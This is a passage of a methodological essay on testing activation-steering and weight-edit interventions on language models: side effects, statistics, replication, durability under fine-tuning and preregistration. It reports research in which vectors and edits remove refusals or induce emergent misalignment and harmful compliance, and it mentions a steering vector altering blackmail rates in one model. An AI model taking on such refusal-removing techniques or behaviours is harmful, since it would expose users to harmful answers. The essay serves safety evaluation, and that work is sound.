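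Researchers disagree about that explanation. Li and colleagues found that vectors pointing away from the model's refusal direction helped jailbreaks most, with a correlation of −0.92 or stronger in five of their six models. Ong and colleagues found no useful relationship between similarity to the refusal direction and the change in refusals, and they warn that low similarity doesn't make a vector safe. Li and colleagues measured jailbreaks using about nine vectors per model, judging by their p-values, while Ong and colleagues scored replies to borderline requests using about 50.

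Li and colleagues' follow-up suggests that overlap with refusal is at most part of the cause. When they removed the refusal component from each vector, the vector's effect on jailbreaks fell by only 11 to 25 per cent on average, depending on the model. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports more success with removing a component found by optimisation, which restores safety with little loss of the intended effect. A developer can try either repair, but should then rerun the safety tests instead of assuming that it worked.

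### Narrow training, broad effects

Patching a model by fine-tuning it can have even stranger side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated open-ended questions. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published an account of it in 2026.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the follow-up work. Other researchers have produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, using training data such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and with weight changes as small as a single rank-one update. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how far its effects will spread. Some researchers have also found ways to reduce the effect, for example by penalising changes to the model's probabilities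 outside the training task.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether steering can have the same effect. They derived a vector from the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the original model, and added this vector to the original model. The table shows the share of harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark that got a coherent harmful answer.

| Model | Original | Trained on insecure code | Original with vector |
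|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Vectors derived from training on secure code had no comparable effect. They are a good sham control because they share the programming content and the training, so this result suggests that the insecure examples caused the harm.

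This probably isn't emergent misalignment in the original sense. Betley and colleagues' models became hostile in open-ended conversation but could still refuse direct requests for harm. StrongREJECT consists of such requests, so the table mostly shows a loss of refusals. Emergent misalignment and loss of refusals can differ a lot. On StrongREJECT, training on insecure code made the Gemma and Llama models slightly safer.

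Incoherent text can also hide a harmful effect. As Cao and colleagues strengthened the vector on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of harmful answers rose to 37.4 per cent. At twice that strength, it was zero, because only 4 of 313 replies were still coherent.

### Steering only when needed

Most messages to a chat model contain no false claim, so a vector that is always on has more opportunities to do harm than to help. A natural remedy is to apply it only to messages that contain a false claim.

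Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do this with a gate. For an ordinary steering vector, their method amounts to:

h′ = h + g(h) αv

The gate g(h) lies between 0 and 1. It comes from a simple classifier trained on the activations of 32 sentences showing the unwanted behaviour and 32 neutral ones. If the classifier does not detect the unwanted behaviour, g is close to zero and the activation hardly changes.

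They tested the gate on toxic language. For every method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5 per cent or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3 per cent. The average toxicity scores were:

| Model | Unmodified | Vector always on | Vector with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
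| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

The gate improved the result on all three models with about the same damage to fluency and general knowledge. The experiment doesn't show whether the intervention changes refusals or flattery, which neither limit covers.

Siu and colleagues tested more behaviours, with mixed results. Their version, conditional steering, applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the target cases. When they steered towards harmful compliance, it was as effective as unfiltered steering and had much smaller side effects. It worked poorly against bias, probably because questions that test for bias look like ordinary questions, so the vector comes on too often. The vector can also still do harm in the conversations where it's on. When they used conditional steering to reduce one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the model became more likely to give harmful answers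 and far more biased.

Another approach changes the push itself. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for a new activation x that has the same length as the old one, h, and reaches a chosen cosine with the target direction. Among all the activations that qualify, they pick the one with the lowest value of:

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

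Σ is a matrix computed from the model's activations on ordinary text. It gives a larger penalty to changes along directions that the model uses heavily, whereas ordinary steering ignores this difference between directions. For example, if Σ assigns a weight of 9 to one direction and 1 to another at right angles to it, a shift of 0.5 has a penalty of 2.25 along the first and 0.25 along the second.

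In the best case, the method preserved 20 per cent more accuracy on other tasks than adding a vector did, at equal steering success. Steering success was measured by how often the model complied with harmful requests, so the experiment shows that the method protects reasoning while safety is being deliberately removed. Ordinary text contains few refusals, so Σ may put little weight on the directions that refusals depend on. A developer could protect those directions by giving them extra weight, which the method allows.

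### A margin for each protected behaviour

Every intervention will change something else about the model, so the developer has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' limits on perplexity and MMLU are a good start because they are explicit and the same for every method. A non-inferiority test would be stricter because it would require the whole confidence interval to fall within the limit.

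Each protected behaviour needs its own non-inferiority margin, because a loss of 1 point can be trivial for one and disastrous for another. One way to set the margins is to work back from the benefit:

M = f · G · p / (w · q)

G is the gain in the target behaviour in percentage points, and p is the share of messages where that behaviour matters. q is the share of messages where the protected behaviour matters, and w is how bad one failure of that behaviour is compared with one missed correction. f is the fraction of the benefit that the developer is willing to lose to this side effect.

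Suppose the vector corrects 20 points more false claims, and 5 per cent of messages contain one. That makes one extra correction per 100 messages. The developer is willing to lose half of this benefit to side effects and divides that half equally among three protected behaviours, so f is 1/6 for each:

| Protected behaviour | Share of messages, q | Weight, w | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
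| Not contradicting users who are right | 40% | 1 | 0.42 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90% | 1 | 0.19 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.17 |

The margins are tight because true claims and harmless requests are much more common than false claims. Luo and colleagues allowed their vectors to lose up to 10 points when users were right. With the shares in this example, a 10-point loss would spoil four replies in every 100 messages to gain one correction.

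The weights are value judgements, and the results depend heavily on them. If one harmful answer is weighted the same as only 100 missed corrections, the margin for harmful answers rises to 1.7 points. Some developers will refuse to trade severe harms against convenience, and they can set a fixed limit for grades 4 and 5 instead of using the formula. Xiong and colleagues' vector for reducing needless refusals raised harmful answers by 36.5 points, so it would fail under any of these choices.

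A non-inferiority test also rightly requires evidence that any harm from the vector is acceptably small. The 67-behaviour study counted an effect as zero if it missed the significance threshold. That makes sense for mapping which behaviours are linked, but it would be a poor safety rule, because a small test finds few significant harms even when the vector is harmful. Under a non-inferiority rule, a small test gives a wide interval, so the vector fails.

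If the vector has to pass every test, the developer doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, since extra tests only make it harder to pass. But they also make a harmless vector more likely to fail. One with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 12 per cent chance of passing them all. It's better to set strict margins for a few severe harms and monitor the other behaviours than to require a formal pass on all 67.

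### After release

Tests before release can cover only the messages the developer thought of. After release, the developer should log the model version, vector, layer, strength and gate used for each reply, because changing any of them creates a new treatment. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

The log should contain expected and unexpected events. For the vector against false claims, expected events include needless contradictions, refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful requests. To find unexpected events, the developer needs an open channel for complaints and reviewers who regularly read randomly chosen conversations without knowing whether the vector was on. Each event should get a severity grade before anyone decides whether the vector caused it.

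Developers can then make a comparison that drug regulators can't, by rerunning a sample of real messages without the vector, with users' permission or with personal details removed. If the model refuses 3.0 per cent of the sampled messages with the vector and 2.1 per cent without it, the vector accounts for about 0.9 points, apart from sampling noise. Developers don't have to guess the rate from complaints. The comparison is reliable only for the next reply, because a different reply would have led the user to write something else.

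The last part of the plan is a stopping rule. The developer could release the vector to 1 per cent of users first, and decide beforehand to switch it off after any confirmed event of grade 4 or 5 that disappears on the rerun, or if the loss on any protected behaviour exceeds its margin. A vector is easy to switch off, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would with a drug, and developers can set the threshold for stopping low. However, if a small release records no harms, that is only weak evidence that rare harms are absent.

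## How many prompts, samples and models are enough?

The right number depends on the claim. Forty prompts can reveal a very large effect on one model, but detecting a difference of a few percentage points takes about a thousand or more. A claim about language models in general needs many models, and extra prompts can't make up for having tested only one.

### Eleven prompts that changed

Suppose a researcher runs 40 prompts with and without a fix. The model gives 12 bad answers without the fix and 5 with it. The fix corrects 9 bad answers, turns 2 good ones bad, and doesn't change whether the other 29 are good or bad.

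Those 29 prompts say nothing about whether the fix does more good than harm. If it did equal amounts of both, each of the 11 changed prompts would be as likely to be a breakage as a repair, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 9 or more repairs would be:

(55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 67 / 2,048 ≈ 0.033

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives p ≈ 0.065, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Medical researchers call this calculation the exact McNemar test. If 400 prompts gave the same proportions, there would be 90 repairs and 20 breakages, and p would be about one in a hundred billion.

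*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more common formula for paired comparisons, which divides the average difference by its standard error. On the 40 prompts it yields p ≈ 0.027, so the fix would pass. The formula relies on an approximation that works well with many prompts but can give too low a p-value with only 11 changed answers, while the exact test tends to give one that is too high. If the result is significant under only one of the two tests, the experiment needs more prompts.

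Miller also shows how to choose the number in advance. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true improvement δ at the 0.05 threshold, the number of prompts is:

n = 7.85 × (variance of the paired differences) / δ²

If the fix changes 27.5 per cent of answers, as it did here, the formula gives:

| True improvement | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 17.5 points | 63 |
| 10 points | 208 |
| 5 points | 856 |
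| 3 points | 2,390 |

Miller's own example needs only 969 questions to detect 3 points, because it assumes scores that vary less from question to question.

Testing against a tight safety margin also takes many prompts. In the earlier example, the developer would accept a loss of at most 0.42 points in replies to users who are right. Suppose the vector changes one in a hundred of those replies, fixing as many as it breaks. The developer would then need about 4,450 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the loss is within the margin.

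### Ten samples of one prompt

A researcher with 40 prompts might sample ten answers to each and report 400 results. But answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If n is the number of prompts, m the number of samples per prompt and ρ the correlation between answers to the same prompt, the equivalent number of independent answers is:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 400 results carry as much information as 400/5.5, or about 73, independent answers. Taking a hundred samples per prompt would raise this number only to 79, and more samples could never raise it above 80. Four hundred different prompts, sampled once each, would give 400 independent answers.

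Miller advises against removing the randomness of sampling by always taking the model's most likely token. Suppose the chance of a correct answer to a true-or-false question varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Taking the most likely token turns each chance into 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions. It can also shift the average. If the chances run from one-third to 1, the average rises from 67 to 75 per cent, although users who sample from the model would still get correct answers 67 per cent of the time.

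Prompts can also be related. MGSM, a maths test, contains the same problems in several languages, and DROP asks several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic models, the standard error was 1.9 times as large on MGSM and 3 times as large on DROP. A standard error three times as large means the test is only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

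The same applies to a researcher who writes ten paraphrases of each false claim. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with paraphrases by resampling whole questions when it estimates uncertainty. It cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the standard error is half the correct size, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) now makes these corrections, so they take almost no effort.

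As another check, *A Calibrated Instrument* compares two sets of samples from the same model. Any difference between them must be noise. If two runs of the plain model disagree on 8 of 40 prompts, a fix that changes 11 is much weaker evidence of a real effect.

### No failures in 50 trials

When a test finds no failures at all, the usual standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A better method is to ask how high the true failure rate r could be before a clean result became surprising. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a simple upper limit:

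r ≈ 3/n

An intervention that never fails in 50 trials could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent, and one that never fails in 3,000 trials could have a rate of 0.1 per cent. After Qi and Jiang tightened their rule for stopping a model's reasoning early, all 54 early stops were correct, but the true error rate could still be about 5 per cent.

The trials have to be independent. Five harmful requests sampled ten times each give 50 results, but the researcher can infer little from them about a sixth request.

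### Prompts that move the wrong way

A drug can help patients on average and still harm some of them. An intervention on a model can likewise make results worse on some prompts, and running every prompt with and without the intervention shows which ones.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report the effect of steering on each example. They tested difference-of-means vectors for 40 behaviours on Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, using questions with two lettered options. For each question, they measured the gap between the logits of the two options at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the results. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer. For several behaviours, almost half the slopes were negative.

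The answer format explains part of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced their training examples, so the intended answer was equally often A or B, and equally often "Yes" or "No" where those were the options. Even so, many vectors worked better when the intended answer was one particular letter or word, and that letter or word differed between behaviours. This accounted for much of the variation for some behaviours, but left most of it unexplained for others.

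*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in 36 of these datasets on Llama-2-7B. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, though the average effect was still positive. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour.

Testing more prompts will not reveal that a vector backfires on a third of them if researchers look only at the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve and a third are negative, the mean is about 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 prompts, the mean is nearly ten standard errors above zero, which is highly statistically significant.

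A negative shift can be harmless, because the model may still give the same answer. Reports should therefore include the number of repaired and broken answers as well as the spread of shifts, including the worst tenth. In the 40-prompt example, the fix broke 2 of the 28 answers that had been good, or 7 per cent, with an interval from about 1 to 24 per cent. Reporting only the overall improvement of 17.5 points would hide these broken answers.

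With random sampling, some of those breakages may be due to chance, so the researcher should rerun the affected prompts several times. If the affected prompts share a feature, such as a medical topic, the researcher should test that pattern on new prompts, because people can find patterns in almost any small group.

### Can training examples predict reliability?

Testing every vector on hundreds of prompts takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for warning signs in the activations used to build the vector. Braun and colleagues found two. One is that the difference between a correcting and an agreeing reply varies widely in direction from one training pair to the next, so the average difference may suit few of the pairs.

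The other sign is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, measures this as the distance between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the averages are 10 apart but the standard deviation is 20, d′ is only 0.5. Vectors with a higher d′ had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions.

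For most behaviours in the thesis, a vector built from 150 training pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Adding pairs beyond 150 hardly changes the vector, so it is unlikely to make an unreliable one reliable.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, September 2026) extends the evidence to six models from three families. Bhattarai and Alhanai divided the squared length of each vector by the total variance within the two groups. Across 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering, so it accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation. The correlation hardly changed when they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers.

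Bas and Novak seem to contradict this. Across their 50 behaviours, separation correlated at −0.045 with how strongly the steered model expressed the behaviour. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance can't explain the difference from a correlation of 0.76. But they describe their measure as a raw difference and didn't divide it by the spread. In the example above, a raw difference would rank the pair of groups with d′ = 0.5 ahead of the pair with d′ = 4. They also describe the measure inconsistently, in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores.

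The studies also measured different outcomes. Bas and Novak had a judge model score free text, whereas the studies that found a relationship measured logits on multiple-choice questions. Testing d′ on free text would show which difference explains the conflict. Until then, a low d′ is a good reason to discard a vector early, but a high d′ is no substitute for testing the model's replies.

### From one model to models in general

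For a claim about models in general, the sample size is the number of models tested. Testing an intervention with ten thousand prompts on one model can give a precise estimate of its effect on that model, but it gives little evidence about whether the intervention works on others, just as ten thousand blood-pressure readings from one patient give little evidence about other patients.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine trials from different hospitals or countries, and they have statistics for it. Suppose a fix improves the results of five models by 20, 15, 12, 2 and −4 points, and each figure has a standard error of 3. The average is 9. Cochran's Q measures how far the results scatter around the average d̄:

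Q = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / sᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the improvement in model i and sᵢ its standard error. If the fix had the same true effect on all k models, Q would be about k − 1, or 4. It is 42.7. A related statistic, I², estimates the share of the scatter that sampling error can't explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 91 per cent

The choice of analysis then changes the conclusion. If the researcher assumes the true effect is the same in all models, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 12 points. If the researcher instead treats the five models as a sample from a population in which the effect varies, the interval for the average effect runs from −3 to 21, and a prediction interval for the next model runs from about −20 to 38. More prompts would hardly narrow the last two intervals, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five models.

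Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats the questions as a random sample but the models as fixed. That is the right analysis for ranking six particular models, but a researcher who wants to predict results for a seventh has to treat the models as a sample too.

Real models are never a random sample, and many are closely related. Da Silva and colleagues tested 36 models from 14 families, which probably provide less information than 36 unrelated models would. They also checked whether features such as the number of layers, vocabulary size and type of attention might explain why steering worked on some models and not others. They found no clear pattern, apart from one model that behaved unlike all the rest. Without such a pattern, a developer has no good substitute for testing the model that people will use.

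More encouragingly, Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability depends mainly on the dataset. But two models are too few to establish how much models vary, and Da Silva and colleagues tested different steering methods. A behaviour that steers well in one model may be a good candidate for the next, but the developer still has to test it there.

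### When another team tries it

A team that reruns its own code on new prompts will repeat any mistake in the code. Independent replication is useful partly because other people may notice the mistake.

Da Silva and colleagues found a scoring error in DoLa, the method for making answers more factual. The original researchers had added up scores without first converting them to log-probabilities, which could favour or penalise long answers. They calculated that DoLa raised one measure of truthfulness on the first Llama model from 0.41 to 0.64. The corrected figure was 0.52, so more than half the gain came from the error.

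Replication can also uncover problems that the first team had no reason to look for, as when the UK team's bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail in GLM-5. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, another example, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) retested four published methods of fine-tuning a model to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". The original evaluations had used only hints that named a wrong answer, and had placed them in the same position as in training.

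Gupta and colleagues trained all four methods on the same data and applied them to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every method made the models follow wrong hints less, but correct hints lost about as much influence, so the models had learned to discount the hint rather than judge it. The patches also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training prompts put it before the question, and when it came at the very end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow it. Testing a thousand more prompts with the hint at the start would not have revealed this. Varying the prompts as users might, or testing a chat fix in an agent, is often more useful than adding more prompts.

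### Does a patch survive further training?

Developers often train a model further after they have fixed it, and users of open-weight models do the same. This later training may undo a fix that worked when it was tested.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built two interventions into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One removed the direction linked to refusals, and the other amplified a direction linked to short answers. They then trained the models further, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that another model scores highly. The averages were:

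| Outcome | Original | With edit | Then trained on examples | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Training on examples reversed most of the first edit, even though only about one in a thousand of those examples contained a refusal. Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. After training on examples, the edit for short answers kept its full effect in the three Llama models, but lost about 70 per cent of it in Qwen3-14B and all of it in SOLAR-10.7B. The two kinds of training used different data, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally reverses less of an edit.

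On average, further training reversed only 0.4 per cent of the change the edit had made along the chosen direction, even where the old behaviour came back. The models apparently produced that behaviour in another way. A developer who finds the edit intact in the weights therefore can't conclude that it still works.

Studies of edited facts also find large differences between models. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in several models and then trained them on unrelated tasks. When the training adjusted all the weights, the success rate of the edits fell by an average of 4.5 per cent in GPT-J, 35 per cent in GPT2-XL and 74 per cent in Llama 2. Training only the unedited layers damaged the edits more than training every layer. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive less well than facts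 learned in the original training, possibly because an edit changes only a few layers and relies on a single phrasing.

The effects of broader training may last longer. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), most of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that a behaviour survived harmless further training much better when the developers had added an earlier preparatory stage, but this result comes from a single run.

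A test of whether an edit's effect survives further training needs an unedited control, because the training itself can change the target behaviour. Glass and colleagues also ran their reinforcement learning on the unedited models, whose average answer length fell from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the edit shortened answers by 47.1 tokens. Afterwards, the edited models' answers were 36.5 tokens shorter than those of the unedited models that had the same training, so 77 per cent of the effect survived. Comparing the edited models with the unedited models from before reinforcement learning would suggest that all of it did.

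## Does fixing the analysis in advance help?

Fixing the analysis in advance stops a researcher from trying many settings or outcomes and reporting the luckiest one as though it were the only one. It helps most when the final test uses prompts that nobody has tried before. It can't make up for a faulty test. And when an experiment takes only an afternoon, readers often can't tell whether the researcher wrote the plan before running it.

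### The best of 100 settings

Suppose a researcher tests a worthless vector at 20 layers and 5 strengths on 50 prompts. At every setting, the model has a 30 per cent chance of correcting the user, the same as without the vector. The measured rates still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best setting should look about 16 points better than no vector. That is 23 corrections out of 50 instead of 15. A single setting chosen beforehand would do at least that well only 1.2 per cent of the time, so a researcher who ignores the other 99 would report a p-value of 0.012.

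Real settings aren't independent. Neighbouring layers often give similar vectors, and all the settings share the same 50 prompts, so an easy batch of prompts raises every score, including the one without the vector. If every pair of settings has correlation ρ, the expected false gain in points is about:

16 × √(1 − ρ)

This gives about 11 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 8 at 0.75.

The researcher can remove the bias without knowing ρ by choosing the setting on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another. Luck on the selection prompts doesn't carry over to the confirmation prompts, so a worthless vector will average 30 per cent on the second set. But a researcher who tries another setting after each failure is using the confirmation prompts for selection too.

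*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) cites a measurement of this bias by Hu and Tang, who studied programs that improve themselves by keeping any change that raises their score. When the programs used 16 test items to select changes, their final score was 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on new items. The gap was far smaller with 256 items.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied five models that sometimes write a wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks, then ran the tests on 2,253 new cases. Of 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and they also reported the six failures. On Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the direction reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in new integration problems. The same intervention reversed almost none on Phi-4, although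 the layers that write the sign had been just as easy to locate in that model.

Separating the data has a drawback. Layer 34 of Phi-4 stands out when the two sets are combined, but the confirmatory tests didn't include it because it wasn't among the layers chosen beforehand.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Preregistration means putting the hypotheses, endpoints and analysis in a dated public record before seeing the data. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements, all funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered its outcomes before publication, and 17 found a benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials had registered theirs, and only 2 found a benefit.

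Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their investigators had been free to call that the main result, as many as 14 of the 25 could have claimed success, almost the same share as before 2000.

Other things changed over the same period. Kaplan and Irvin note that ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and that the institute became more involved in designing trials. More papers also accounted for every patient. Placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, so a shift to tougher comparisons doesn't explain the fall.

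A change in what the trials measured may also explain some of the decline in beneficial results. The primary outcome was a surrogate, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, in roughly half of the early trials but in only 4 of the 25 later ones, and surrogates may be easier to improve. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share that found a benefit still fell, from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

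Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Their 8 per cent success rate is also low for large trials, since *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120 very large trials.

Registering an outcome protects readers only if someone compares the registration with the paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They accepted any change of outcome that the paper declared. Even so, only 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes appeared as primary outcomes, and the papers contained 365 undeclared new ones. Goldacre and colleagues sent correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Each trial took one to seven hours to check.

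Psychologists have tried a stricter format called a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. According to its preprint, the gap was nearly as large when direct replications were excluded, with 50 per cent supported in registered reports and 96 per cent in ordinary papers.

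This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the format causes. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and the format combines a fixed plan with a promise to publish. Preregistration alone doesn't include that promise, and the evidence that it lowers the share of positive results is mixed. Researchers also depart from their plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting papers and found that more than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis and about a fifth changed the direction of one.

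### A failed vector and a failed forecast

Luo and colleagues' work on the vector against agreeing with users is one of the most thorough examples of preregistration for an internal intervention. Before seeing the results, they fixed the thresholds and the number of shams, and ruled out any later change meant to reverse a verdict. After the vector failed, they discovered that many of the shuffled shams pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector. They could have used this as a good excuse to drop the shuffled comparison, but they published it as a later analysis and left the verdict unchanged.

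Their record also includes details that an ordinary paper might have left out. They registered the test on Gemma-3-27B only after seeing partial results from the other two models. An analysis program had combined results for users who were right and users who were wrong, although the plan kept them separate. They corrected the program and kept both versions. They also kept an earlier preregistered study in which both effects were the opposite of what they had expected.

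Pinto's record contains a failed forecast. Pinto built a predictor of how far the midpoint of a model's dose-response curve moves between chat and agent use. It ranked the shifts perfectly across the first four models, and still did when a fifth was added. A perfect ranking of four models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only 24 possible orders, and a researcher who tried 24 useless predictors should expect one to get the order right.

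Before measuring Gemma-3-12B's dose-response curves, Pinto registered the prediction that its midpoint would be higher in an agent and that, after rescaling, the shift would be the largest of six models. Gemma's midpoint was 38 per cent lower in the agent, and Pinto published the result as a refutation of the formula behind the prediction. Without the registration, Gemma could easily have been dismissed as an unusual model, particularly since the formula was extrapolating far beyond the data used to fit it.

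### When the plan is faulty

A plan can contain rules that nobody ever applies. Pinto's project had 299 registered decision rules, each with a list of possible verdicts, and Pinto searched the code to see whether it could produce each verdict. In completed studies, it could not produce 12 of them. Eight had an explanation, such as a second stage that never ran. The other four were all the possible verdicts of two rules, so the project had never applied either rule. Pinto added the missing code, and both predictions were right, but the test was no longer blind because the data had already been collected.

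The search program was also faulty at first, accepting such loose matches that it found no missing verdicts. Pinto then checked the repaired version on 170 verdicts that the code had definitely produced, and it found them all.

A simpler approach would be to run the analysis on invented data before freezing the plan, once with an effect and once without, and check that it gives the right result both times. Luo and colleagues did this with one detection rule. The original version detected 6 of 18 planted effects, while the revised version detected all 18 and correctly rejected 6 cases with no effect.

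Two hundred and ninety-nine rules are also too many for most readers to check. An AI research loop wrote Pinto's registrations, and as this becomes common, long plans will take almost no effort to produce. Readers could more easily hold a researcher to a short plan with one or two primary endpoints.

An analysis plan fixed in advance keeps any mistakes it contains. Xu and Chen study harnesses, the software that sets a model's prompts and token limits and reads its answers, rather than the model's internals. An earlier search for a better harness had found an improvement that held up on new data. An audit then found that every call had sent the model the correct answer, presented as the model's own earlier reply. Repeating the test couldn't reveal this, because every run had the same fault. When Xu and Chen planted known faults, repeating the test with the same software clearly reproduced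 the resulting distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

Xu and Chen preregistered four studies, and the fourth shows how hard it is to decide how much a departure from the plan should count against a study. They had promised in the plan to commit a list of hashes to the project's record before the replication runs began. A hash is a short code computed from a file or text that changes if the content does, so the list would have fixed the exact wording of every prompt. They saved the hashes on the machine that ran the study but didn't commit them in time. They disclosed this early but didn't class it as a deviation until a review by Codex, an AI coding tool, after the results were known.

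Under the study's own rule, any deviation from the plan made every claim descriptive, meaning that the numbers stand but can't be used as confirmation. All 12 claims therefore lost their verdicts, including the five that had met their criteria, though none of the 8,426 numbers in the analysis changed.

The decision was honest, but the rule shouldn't penalize a missing hash, which makes the record harder to check, as heavily as a switched endpoint, which can turn a failure into a success. Equal penalties also give researchers a reason not to record small mistakes. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Comparing dream to reality* that following a plan isn't always feasible or even desirable. It would be better to specify in advance which deviations make a claim no longer confirmatory, and to disclose all deviations.

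### Running the experiment before registering it

A researcher with an open-weight model can secretly run a study, look at the results and then register it, all within hours. A drug company can't do that with a trial on 3,000 patients. If the researcher tries 20 worthless interventions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. The researcher can then register that one and run it again, and it will produce the same result if the prompts are the same and there is no random sampling.

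Many registrations can't rule this out. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) discloses that its preregistrations are timestamped, hashed files in the project's own repository, not entries in an outside registry. Agarwal and colleagues froze their plan in git, a program that tracks versions of files. A hash can show that a plan hasn't changed, but not that the researcher ran no experiment before writing it or didn't write 19 other plans. Xu and Chen registered their fourth study with the Open Science Framework, an outside registry, which establishes the date of registration but not what they did beforehand.

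The objection applies mainly to successes on data the researcher could already have used. If the registered test uses new prompts, private runs do little harm because they serve as a pilot study. Researchers also have little reason to stage a failure, so Luo and colleagues' negative verdict and Pinto's wrong forecast are credible even if we don't trust the timestamps.

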